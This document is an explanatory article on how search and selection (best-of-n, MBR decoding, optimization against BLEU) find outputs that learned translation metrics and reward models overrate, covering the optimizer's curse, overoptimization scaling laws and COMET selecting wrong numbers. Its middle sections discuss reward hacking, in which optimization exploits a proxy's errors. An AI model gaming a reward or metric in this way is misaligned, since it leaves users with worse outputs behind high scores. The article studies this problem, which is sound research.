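# Using Search and Optimization to Find Bad Outputs That Learned Text Metrics Score Highly

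## Learned metrics and what it means to fool one

A learned metric is a neural model that scores machine-generated text, most often a translation, in place of a human judge. These models can make errors, as Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) show in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They used a translation model to sample 100 English translations of a German sentence about someone called Green who left a band in 1970, then had COMET, a widely used learned metric, select the best one. COMET selected "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980." This translation is fluent but has the wrong year. The older metric chrF++, which counts shared words and characters, selected a translation with the correct year.

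Researchers use metrics to compare translation systems, choose among outputs and train models, so an error like this one can affect far more than a single sentence. The score also comes without an explanation that would reveal the error. Several studies therefore look for such errors by searching for the outputs that a metric scores highest and checking whether those outputs are any good.

### What a metric takes in and returns

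The older metrics, called lexical metrics, count overlaps between a translation and a reference, which is a human translation of the same source. BLEU measures the share of the translation's n-grams (runs of consecutive words) that also occur in the reference, and penalizes translations that are too short. chrF compares runs of characters instead. Lexical metrics are easy to audit because anyone can check what matched. But they use wording as a proxy for meaning, so, as Amrhein and Sennrich note, an antonym lowers a translation's BLEU score exactly as much as a synonym does.

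BLEURT replaces the counting with a prediction from the same two texts, the reference and the hypothesis (the field's word for the translation under evaluation). BERT, a pretrained language model, turns the pair into a vector $v$, and a linear layer turns the vector into a score, $\hat{y} = Wv + b$. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error between $\hat{y}$ and human ratings of some thousands of translations. That is not much data for a large model, so before this training, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) trained it on about 6.5 million artificial sentence pairs, made by paraphrasing Wikipedia sentences, replacing words in them and dropping words.

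COMET adds the source. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, pass the source, the hypothesis and the reference separately through a multilingual language model and average the word vectors of each text, which leaves one vector per sentence: $s$, $h$ and $r$. A small regression network then receives the combination

$$[\,h;\ r;\ h \odot s;\ h \odot r;\ |h-s|;\ |h-r|\,]$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and returns a predicted human rating. One consequence bears on the Green sentence. The regression network never receives the words themselves, so if "1970" and "1980" leave nearly the same trace in the sentence vectors, it has almost nothing to penalise.

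A quality estimation (QE) metric scores a translation without a reference. Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022) built a common one, *CometKiwi*, on the COMET framework. *An Explainable Approach to Document-level Translation Evaluation with Topic Modeling* (2026) describes CometKiwi as encoding the source and the hypothesis and predicting a human rating from them. Such a metric can score translations of new text that has no reference, so it is useful for choosing among candidates while a system is running.

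BARTScore needs no human ratings at all. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, start from the idea that a good hypothesis should be easy to generate from the source or the reference. They take BART, a pretrained model that generates text, and compute how probable it makes the text $y$, token by token, given another text $x$. With equal weight on each of the $m$ tokens the score is

$$\text{BARTScore} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

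When $x$ is the source and $y$ is the hypothesis, the score is meant to measure faithfulness. When $x$ is the reference and $y$ is the hypothesis, it measures a kind of precision, and swapping the two gives a kind of recall. Yuan and colleagues average these two scores for translation. The formula rewards probability under BART, and a text can be probable for reasons unrelated to whether it is a correct translation.

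Language models can also serve as judges. For GEMBA, Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, gave a GPT model the source, the translation and optionally a reference, and prompted it for a score from 0 ("no meaning preserved") to 100 ("perfect meaning and grammar"), without training it on ratings. Without a reference, GPT-4 gave a score of exactly 95 to about 60 percent of the segments (roughly, sentences) in their test, so a search for the top score from such a judge would often end in a tie.

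The line between judges and trained metrics has since blurred. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, made the latest version of Google's MetricX by fine-tuning Gemma 3, an open-weights language model. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models, which supply the training signal when developers tune language models by reinforcement learning, do the same job as metrics because both score the quality of text. Researchers in the two areas rarely cite each other's work, by Gehrmann's count, and they repeat each other's mistakes.

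### How researchers validate metrics

Researchers trust a learned metric when its scores agree with human ratings. This agreement is tested mainly at WMT, an annual machine translation conference. Teams submit translation systems, annotators rate the outputs, and organisers measure how closely each metric's scores match the ratings.

MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics) is the most careful rating scheme used at WMT. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster et al., 2021) defined the version that WMT later adopted. Professional translators see the whole document, mark up to five errors in each segment, and give every error a category and a severity. A major error counts 5 points and a minor one 1 point, except that a minor punctuation error counts 0.1. A segment too garbled for raters to identify individual errors gets 25. Each rater's score for a segment is the sum of these points,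 so one major and two minor errors score 7. The final score is the average over the raters, and lower scores are better.

Kocmi and Federmann compared metrics with MQM ratings of 54 sets of translations, mostly from systems at WMT 2022, in three language pairs. System-level accuracy is the share of system pairs that a metric ranks in the same order as the human ratings. For single segments, Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by their sum, with an adjustment for ties. A tau of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

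| Metric | Takes in | System-level accuracy | Kendall's tau, English–German segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA with GPT-4 | source, hypothesis, reference | 89.8% | 0.36 |
| BLEURT-20 | hypothesis, reference | 84.7% | 0.34 |
| COMET-22 | source, hypothesis, reference | 83.9% | 0.37 |
| CometKiwi | source, hypothesis | 78.8% | 0.29 |
| chrF | hypothesis, reference | 73.4% | 0.21 |
| BLEU | hypothesis, reference | 70.8% | 0.17 |

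Results like these are why learned metrics displaced BLEU in much of the field. They are good at telling which of two systems is better but much weaker at judging single sentences, which is the level at which a search operates. The ranking in the table is not settled, either. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) found that large language models ranked highest at the system level, but that chrF and two other metrics not trained on ratings outranked the trained ones at the segment level. They call the result surprising and say it needs more analysis. WMT (2026) has since announced another round, with more weight on judging translations in context.

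Even if a metric agreed perfectly with the raters, that agreement would be measured only on the outputs that had been submitted and rated. The metric's scores for any other text could change by any amount without affecting the measured agreement. Validation therefore constrains a metric's scores on ordinary outputs, but elsewhere they are constrained only as far as training happens to generalise.

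The ordinary outputs also cover a rather narrow range of quality. In the English–German data of Freitag and colleagues, the seven machine systems averaged between 2.02 and 2.99 points per segment on the scale that runs to 25, or about half a major error each, though single segments vary much more. When Sellam and colleagues built BLEURT, they warned that a metric trained on ratings from 2015 might fail to tell the best systems of 2019 apart, because translations would have become better than the rated ones. A search can also move towards worse or merely stranger text. Amrhein and Sennrich point out that COMET's training data came mostly from beam search, the usual method, which looks for the most probable translation. Random samples from a translation model are often worse, and errors that are common among them may hardly occur in beam search output. Metrics from 2025 still have this problem.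 Lavie and colleagues report that specially built test sets show them to be susceptible to fluent text with irrelevant content and unstable on low-quality outputs.

### What counts as fooling a metric

A fooling output is a text that scores highly on the metric but is low quality according to a judgment independent of the metric.

A "high" score can mean higher than a better candidate's score for the same input. The Green sentence fools COMET in this sense because it scored higher than translations with the right year. It is not a terrible translation, and an MQM rater might mark only one major error in it. "High" can also mean high by the metric's usual standards, so a failure can be clear without a competing candidate. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that a clumsy German text praising a hotel scores 0.87 on BLEURT when the reference is "123"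 and 0.90 when it is the single letter "a".

Showing that an output is bad requires a judge other than the metric being tested. People are the natural choice, but their ratings are slow and expensive, so a study can check only a small part of what a search finds. Raters also disagree. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) gives the agreement between pairs of MQM raters as about 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English, even though these raters are professionals using a scheme that does better than its rivals. Cheaper raters may be wrong. WMT's crowd workers ranked one of the human Chinese–English translations last of the nine entries they rated, while the professionals in Freitag and colleagues' study ranked it second of ten.

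A program can do the checking when the error is narrow enough. Amrhein and Sennrich used regular expressions to extract the numbers from source and translation and then counted mismatches, which takes little effort even for thousands of sentences. The program also flags some correct translations, such as "15:00" for "3 pm" or "fifteen" for "15". They checked the flagged cases by hand and found that about 3 percent of all numbers were false alarms of this sort. The rate was similar for every metric they compared, so the false alarms did not distort the comparison. A more serious limit is that the check covers only numbers, so it passes a translation that gets every number right but reverses the meaning. Someone also has to suspect errors in numbers before writing the check.

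The third option is to score the output with other metrics. If the score stays high under one metric but collapses under the rest, it probably reflects something peculiar to that metric. Yan and colleagues rely on this check and also inspect the texts themselves. The check takes little work and covers every kind of error at once, but the other metrics may share the flaw. Yan and colleagues found that scores rise and fall together when metrics are built on the same pretrained model, as with BLEURT and BERTScore (both on BERT) and COMET and UniTE (both on XLM-RoBERTa). High scores from both COMET and UniTE are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than two. Lexical metrics are more independent, but a fall in BLEU may mean only that the translation uses different words from the reference.

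*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), from WMT's organisers, ranks systems by automatic metrics and warns that the ranking may favour systems that use QE reranking or minimum Bayes risk decoding. QE reranking chooses the candidate that a QE metric scores highest. Minimum Bayes risk decoding chooses the candidate with the highest average score when the other candidates serve as references, which is how COMET came to select the Green sentence. Human ratings decide the official ranking, which seems right when human and automatic verdicts conflict, provided the humans are competent translators.

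### The search problem

Write $M(x, y, r)$ for the score that a metric gives to output $y$ for source $x$ and reference $r$; a QE metric ignores $r$. A search looks for

$$y^{*} = \underset{y \in Y}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ M(x, y, r)$$

where $Y$ is the set of texts the search may return. Afterwards one of the verdicts above settles the quality of $y^{*}$. For a text like the hotel review, which scores well whatever the reference, the quantity to maximise is the average over many inputs, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} M(x_i, y, r_i)$, with a single $y$ for all of them.

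A bad $y^{*}$ is not always evidence of a flaw in the metric, because if every text in $Y$ is bad, even a perfect metric will score a bad one highest. To establish that $M$ is flawed, a researcher must show either that $Y$ contained a better text, as the 100 translations of the Green sentence did, or that the score of $y^{*}$ is too high for its quality, whatever else $Y$ contained.

The studies differ mainly in what they put into $Y$ and how they search it. The simplest method is selection, where $Y$ is a pool of samples from a translation model, small enough to score every member. Other studies train the generator so that its outputs shift towards whatever the metric scores highly, and $Y$ becomes anything the generator can learn to produce. Others use no generator and edit strings directly, trying words and phrases and keeping those that raise the score. $Y$ may then include text that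 no translation system would write.

The more familiar way to test a metric is to take a good translation, insert a mistake chosen in advance, such as a different number, and check whether the score falls. The result is easy to interpret, but it covers only mistakes that somebody thought of, and it depends on what the damaged translation is compared with. In a test of this kind at WMT 2021, COMET mostly scored a correct human translation above one with swapped numbers, yet Amrhein and Sennrich found that it selected wrong numbers from pools of samples. These results are compatible because the WMT test used a clean human translation for comparison, whereas nearly every candidate in a pool of samples has some flaw, and COMET will select one with a wrong number if it penalises the other candidates' flaws more.

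## Why choosing the highest score finds a metric's errors

A metric can be right on average and still overrate the candidate it ranks first. Candidates reach the top of a ranking partly because they are good and partly because the metric overrates them, so choosing the highest score selects for both quality and error. The balance between the two depends on how much the candidates vary in quality and how large the metric's errors are.

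### Quality plus error

For one source sentence, write the score of candidate $i$ as

$$S_i = Q_i + E_i$$

where $Q_i$ is the candidate's true quality, measured from the average of the generator's outputs, and $E_i$ is the metric's error. Suppose that the candidates are independent draws, and that quality and error are independent normal variables with mean zero and standard deviations $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_E$. The errors average zero, so this metric has no general bias.

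When two such variables add up to a known total, the expected share of each is proportional to its variance. A candidate with score $s$ therefore has expected quality

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S = s] = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}\, s$$

and the rest of $s$ is expected error. The best of $n$ candidates has an expected score of $m_n\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}$, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. Multiplying this by the two shares gives

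$$\mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{win}}] = \frac{m_n\,\sigma_Q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[E_{\text{win}}] = \frac{m_n\,\sigma_E^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}}.$$

For $n = 100$, the size of the pool that contained the Green sentence, $m_n$ is about 2.51.

| $\sigma_Q$ | $\sigma_E$ | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Winner's error | Quality of the truly best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
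| 1 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.80 | 0.56 | 2.24 | 1.25 |

The metric is equally accurate in both rows, but the candidates in the lower row are more alike in quality, as one would expect from a better generator. The winner's score is about a fifth lower than in the upper row, but its quality is two thirds lower, and error makes up 80 percent of the score instead of half. As generators improve and their outputs become more uniform, error accounts for more of the apparent gain from selection.

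The correlation between score and quality also falls, from 0.71 to 0.45, although the metric's errors have not grown. Agreement measured on translations from many systems can therefore overstate how well a metric ranks samples from one good system. The lower correlation is realistic. In this model it corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.30, close to CometKiwi's 0.29 on English–German segments in Kocmi and Federmann's comparison, though some of the disagreement between CometKiwi and the human ratings is noise in the ratings.

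### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts know this effect from choosing among investments or projects. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimated value will on average be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. If three options are all worth exactly zero and each is estimated with a standard error of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, all of it error. With thirty options, the average is about 2.

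The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to* that paper (2007) gives it as 0.54 when the true values are one standard error apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. The chance of choosing the best option rises from 73 to 98 percent between those two cases. The original paper gave 0.22 for a separation of one standard error, so the disappointment shrinks more slowly than first reported.

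If $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_E$ are known, we can correct the inflated score by multiplying it by the share of the variance that is due to quality. In the lower row of the table, a score of 2.80 becomes an estimated quality of 0.56. But this shrinks every candidate's score by the same factor, so the same candidate still scores highest.

### Overrating and harm

Overrating means that the winner's score exaggerates a real gain in quality. Harm means that the expected quality of the selected output falls as the search gets stronger, in bad cases below that of a random candidate. The normal model produces overrating but never harm, because the winner's expected quality rises with $m_n$, which rises with $n$.

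In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derived the same formula for expected quality and pointed out that if quality falls, some assumption of the model must be wrong. They did observe a fall. The doubtful assumptions are that the error is normally distributed and that it is independent of quality.

The shape of the error distribution determines the most likely explanation of a very high score. If quality and error are both standard normal and add up to a score of 6, a quality of 3 with an error of 3 is about 8,000 times as likely as an average quality of 0 with an error of 6. If the error instead follows a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values much more often, the average quality with an error of 6 becomes more than eight times as likely as 3 and 3.

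*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the expected quality of outputs that score above a threshold returns to the average for all outputs as the threshold rises. Searching for extreme scores then eventually yields no gain in expected quality. If the independent error is light-tailed, expected quality instead keeps rising with the threshold, without limit if quality itself has none. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

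Some cases fall in between. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) assume that quality has an upper limit. They show that as the search grows, the winner's quality approaches that limit under normal error but levels off below it under Laplace error, which has a heavier tail. Under Student t error, the winner's quality eventually returns to the average, though sometimes only after a very long search. In their simulations with up to 512 candidates, quality rose and then fell whenever the Student t error had six degrees of freedom or fewer. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually fall.

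Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B, an open reward model, to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat, and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. A gradient-guided search for high-scoring token sequences also found no extreme values. They therefore suspect that the falls Gao and colleagues saw came from a dependence between error and quality, though they say a better search might still find heavy tails.

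Dependence between a metric's error and output quality is harmful when the metric is more erratic on bad outputs than on good ones. Gui and colleagues show that if the error is normally distributed and its spread is greatest at one level of quality, an unlimited search converges on that level. If that level is below average, the search does worse than a random pick. In one simulation where this happened, the score still had a rank accuracy of 0.83, so ordinary validation would have given little warning.

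Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the simpler case in which answers are either correct or wrong. Let correct answers have normal scores with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong ones $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, selection first helps and then hurts, and the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at around

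$$n^{\star} = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

With means of 1 and 0 and $\sigma_c = 1$, the turning point is near 3,000 candidates if $\sigma_w$ is 1.25, and near 7 if it is 1.5. The formula is a rough approximation, particularly for small $n$, but it shows how sensitive the turning point is to the spread of the wrong answers. This is worrying for translation metrics, which the WMT organisers found in 2025 to be unstable on low-quality outputs. Experiments are needed to determine whether they are unstable enough to do harm in a pool of realistic size.

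Limiting the range of the score does not help with best-of-$n$ selection. Gui and colleagues show that this selection depends only on how the score ranks the candidates, so rescaling the scores to between 0 and 100 leaves the same winner, as long as it keeps their order. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart in training, but there the average reward counts.

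### How hard a search pushes

These results depend on the strength of the search, which researchers usually measure by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a generator $\pi_0$ and the procedure $\pi$ that generates and then selects,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

This is zero if selection changes nothing, and it grows as the procedure favours outputs that the generator alone would rarely produce.

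For best-of-$n$ the calculation is short. Let $u$ be an output's quantile when all the generator's possible outputs are ranked by score. A single sample has a uniform $u$, and the best of $n$ has density $nu^{n-1}$. If no two outputs tie, the divergence is

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Researchers long used this as the exact value of the divergence, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that it is only an upper bound. The true divergence is smaller when the generator keeps repeating the same sentence, because selection then has few distinct outputs to choose from.

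Choosing the highest-scoring output from a pool of 100 gives a KL divergence from the generator of at most 3.6, and choosing from 1,000 gives at most 5.9. KL grows slowly with pool size, but selection is already severe with 100 candidates, where the winner comes from the top 1 percent of the generator's score distribution 63 percent of the time. Validation measures an average over all outputs, which a flaw confined to that top 1 percent would barely affect.

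### The overoptimization curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how search pressure affects output quality. Human ratings of so many outputs would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model (the "gold" model) in place of human judges. They used its comparisons of pairs of responses to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

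They wrote $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and fitted the gain in gold score with one curve for best-of-$n$ and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

with separate constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. The term $\alpha d$ is roughly what the normal model predicts, since $m_n$ grows approximately as $\sqrt{2\log n}$ and so in proportion to $d$. The term with $\beta$ is the harm. For best-of-$n$ the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

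They attribute the fall mainly to outputs moving away from the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy would learn to reward length, and a strong search would find answers so long that the extra length no longer improved them. Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, and more training data also improved gold scores.

One of their comparisons supports the claim that error makes up more of the gain when the generator is better, though only modestly, because they tried just two model sizes. When they replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter language model with a 6-billion-parameter one, the search raised the gold score less, while the gap between proxy and gold scores stayed almost the same. Error therefore made up more of the improvement in the proxy score.

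KL is not a reliable way to compare different search methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-$n$ to reach the same gain, and its decline also came later. Some changes to a generator increase KL without affecting the score. KL is even less reliable when the error is heavy-tailed, because Kwa and colleagues prove that a generator can then achieve an arbitrarily high expected score at a KL close to zero by rarely producing an extreme output.

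### What later studies confirmed and revised

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the shape of the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that tune a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality.

Rising and then falling is one of four courses that *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives for quality as selection gets stronger. Quality can also improve steadily, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Gui and colleagues explain which of these can occur using the curve of outputs' average true quality against their score quantile $u$. Quality can fall as the number of candidates $n$ grows only if this curve falls somewhere, and it cannot change direction more often than the curve does.

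They then looked for such downturns in public data with 32 responses per prompt and tasks whose answers a program can check. Downturns were rare, and all of them were in code generation. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 candidates produces a KL divergence of at most 2.5, so the test provides little evidence about stronger searches.

In a separate experiment, they scored 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When one reward model, Tulu, was given the question and answer together, accuracy peaked at 64 candidates. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at 4 candidates and was six percentage points lower at 256. Putting a placeholder where the question would go removed most of this loss, so the unfamiliar input format probably caused more of it than the missing information did.

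Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of human comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the KL allowed. Beyond a certain point, in other words, a stronger search is useless without more data. They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 candidates. The peak gain followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, though for the smallest proxy plain $\log M$ fitted about as well. Either way the returns are poor: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40 percent.

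### From reward models to metrics

The algebra applies to any score that ranks candidates, so it covers COMET as well as reward models. The experiments should also carry over to some extent, because both kinds of model learn from human judgments of text and pick up accidental correlations in them. A metric can even be used as a reward model. Gehrmann ran CometKiwi on the hard translation cases of a reward model benchmark, where it beat GPT-4o on translations into German and Chinese but did clearly worse on translations into English. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) notes that a metric overrates the translations it selects and describes this as reward hacking, the usual term for exploiting a reward model's errors.

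Choosing the highest score is in some ways less risky with translation metrics than with the reward models Gao and colleagues studied. A source sentence fixes most of what its translation should contain, which leaves less room for tricks such as padding an answer. Translation researchers also use small pools, often of around a hundred candidates, whereas Gao and colleagues used up to 60,000. A decline that starts at a KL of 8 would not appear in such a small pool, although overrating begins as soon as there are two candidates to choose from.

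The training data gives a reason to expect the opposite. Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on outputs of the same language model that they later optimised, so only the search moved the outputs away from the training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, warns about this shift. Translation metrics learn from other systems' outputs, so the outputs they score already differ from their training data before the search begins.

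Minimum Bayes risk decoding averages a candidate's score over many pseudo-references, so errors specific to one pseudo-reference tend to cancel out. Averaging does not remove an error that the metric makes with every pseudo-reference, such as failing to penalize a wrong year. So $\sigma_E$ may be smaller than in reranking with a single score, but the remaining errors are systematic.

The reward-model evidence also has a gap, because checking a proxy against a gold model counts any error the two share as quality. Checking one metric against another has the same weakness.

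### Which errors will turn up

The model represents the error $E$ only as a number. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates has an expected error of 1.77, but that error could be a wrong year, a missing negation or a fluent sentence about something else. The kind of error depends on what the generator produces and which flaws the metric penalises least, and neither can be worked out from $\sigma_Q$, $\sigma_E$ or the shape of a tail.

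The errors found also depend on the search. Gui and colleagues prove that if a flaw affects only the top fraction $\delta$ of a generator's outputs by score, it can change the expected quality of the highest-scoring output in a pool of $n$ by at most $n\delta$ times the full range of quality. For a flaw in the top ten-thousandth and a pool of 100, that is 1 percent of the range, so a study of such pools could easily miss a failure that a search over strings would find immediately. Searching every string is impossible, since Kwa and colleagues put the number of possible token sequences in even their small experiment at more than $10^{2000}$. Researchers therefore have to run a specific search and read the top-scoring outputs to learn which errors a metric lets through.

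## Minimum Bayes risk decoding and reranking as probes

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding and quality estimation (QE) reranking both use a metric to select translations from a pool of samples. Engineers use them to improve a translation system's output, but they also work as probes of the metric. If two metrics select from the same pool and the selections of one contain more errors, the difference is not due to the generator.

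### How MBR decoding selects a translation

Ideally, MBR decoding would return the translation that scores best on average against everything a human translator might write. Nobody knows that distribution, so the translation model's own distribution stands in for it, and a finite set of samples stands in for the model's distribution. The rule becomes

$$y^{*} = \underset{h \in C}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} u(x, h, s)$$

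where $x$ is the source sentence, $C$ is the candidate pool, $S$ is the set of pseudo-references and $u$ is the utility metric. Metrics such as BLEU and BLEURT ignore $x$. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample translations of $x$ from the model, drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities.
2. Score every candidate against every pseudo-reference.
3. Average each candidate's scores.
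4. Select the candidate with the highest average.

The same samples usually serve as both $C$ and $S$. A pool of 100 then needs 10,000 scores per source sentence, and a pool of 1,000 needs a million. Amrhein and Sennrich kept the computation manageable for COMET by encoding each text only once and running only the small regression network on every pair. Sampling also suits a probe better than beam search. Beam search tends to return near-copies of one probable translation, while samples vary more and include more kinds of error that the metric might score highly.

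Minimum Bayes risk decoding can select a candidate that contains an error. Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and only C has the wrong year. The metric gives a pair the same score whichever text serves as the reference, and it scores AB at 0.80, AC at 0.82 and BC at 0.84. Excluding each candidate's comparison with itself, the average scores are 0.81 for A, 0.82 for B and 0.83 for C, so decoding selects C.

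| Candidate | Year | Average score | Average if a different year costs another 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.81 | 0.785 |
| B | right | 0.82 | 0.795 |
| C | wrong | 0.83 | 0.78 |

C scores highest, at 0.83, even though both other candidates give a different year, because the rest of its text agrees best with theirs. With the extra penalty, B scores highest, at 0.795. The penalty also lowers the scores of A and B, since C is one of their pseudo-references, but only by half as much. With any extra penalty below 0.02, C would still have scored highest. So when a metric selects a candidate with an error, the metric's penalty for that error was too small to outweigh the candidate's other advantages, but not necessarily zero.

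The composition of the pool also matters, because a selected error is most informative about the metric when most of the pool avoided it. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of a large pool has the same wrong year, the rest has the right year, and a mismatch lowers the score by $p$. A candidate with the wrong year then loses $p(1-f)$ on average, and one with the right year loses $pf$, so the wrong year puts a candidate at a disadvantage of only $p(1-2f)$ in the ranking. If half of the pool has the wrong year, the disadvantage is zero. This calculation leaves out the source, which COMET also receives and could in principle use to detect the error.

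### Earlier searches against BLEU

Researchers found errors in this way long before learned metrics became common. In 2012, many of them tuned statistical translation systems with the algorithm PRO, which trained the systems to prefer translations with higher scores on a sentence-level version of BLEU. The resulting translations were too short. *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations* (Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel, 2012) traced much of the problem to the way this version avoids scores of zero. It adds one to the number of matching n-grams, as if the reference contained an extra matching word, but it does not count that word when it penalises short translations. The penalty is therefore too small to offset the precision that a short translation gains. When Nakov and colleagues made PRO optimise BLEU over the whole corpus instead, the translations were the right length.

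A stronger search did more damage, even though it had access to the human reference. Smith, Hardmeier and Tiedemann (2016), in *Climbing Mount BLEU*, started from ordinary German-to-English translations of 52 news documents, proposed random changes to phrases and word order, and kept only those that raised BLEU against the reference. After about 33 million proposals, mean BLEU had risen from 19.3 to 50.4. They then compared 100 sentences from before and after the search, blind, and judged that 59 had become worse, 23 better and 18 were equally good. One of the results begins "the democratic system in this sense, the measures partially undermine the american", which is nonsense made of fragments from the reference in the wrong order.

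MBR decoding has no such access, but its outputs still reflect the metric's biases. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, varied the utility metric and measured the length of the selected translations. Their German–French references averaged 20.2 tokens and random samples from the model averaged 20.0, so the pool had no serious length bias. The selected translations averaged 18.0 tokens with a version of chrF that emphasises precision and 20.9 with one that emphasises recall. The study used only lexical utility metrics, and Müller and Sennrich proposed trying COMET next.

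### Wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich did so the following year. They trained two ordinary translation models, one for each direction between German and English, on about 5.6 million sentence pairs. For each direction, they took about 1,000 sentences from the WMT 2021 test sets and sampled 100 translations of each from the model. The test sets have at least two human translations of every sentence, and neither COMET model was trained on them.

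The 2020 COMET model was trained to predict raters' overall quality scores, and the 2021 model was trained to predict MQM scores. For comparison, Amrhein and Sennrich also used BLEU and chrF++ to select translations from samples by MBR decoding. When they read the outputs, they noticed that MBR decoding with COMET sometimes selected a translation with a wrong number or a misspelled name, even though most of the samples had it right. They then counted how often this happened.

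They compared the numbers in each translation with those in the source, and the personal names with those in the reference. They measured agreement by F1, which combines the share of the translation's numbers or names that occur in the other text with the share of the other text's numbers or names that occur in the translation. A perfect translation can score below 100, because the programs that extract numbers and names make mistakes and some correct translations write a number differently.

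| Translation | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translation | 94.8 | 95.7 | 73.7 | 77.7 |
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| MBR with COMET (2020) | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR with COMET (2021, MQM) | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |

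Beam search is the best of the automatic methods in every column, so random samples contain more of these errors than the most probable translation does. The differences among the MBR rows are more informative about the metrics. The 2020 version of COMET does somewhat worse than the lexical metrics on numbers in both directions. It does much worse than they do on names in translations into German, but matches BLEU on names in translations into English.

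The manual check of the flagged numbers removes the false alarms. Of all numbers in the source or the translation, 4.4 percent were wrong when BLEU selected the translation, 4.6 percent with chrF++, 7.2 percent with COMET from 2020, and 16.6 percent with the COMET version trained on MQM. Training on the more careful MQM ratings did not help here, and selecting with that version led to more than three and a half times as many errors as selecting with chrF++.

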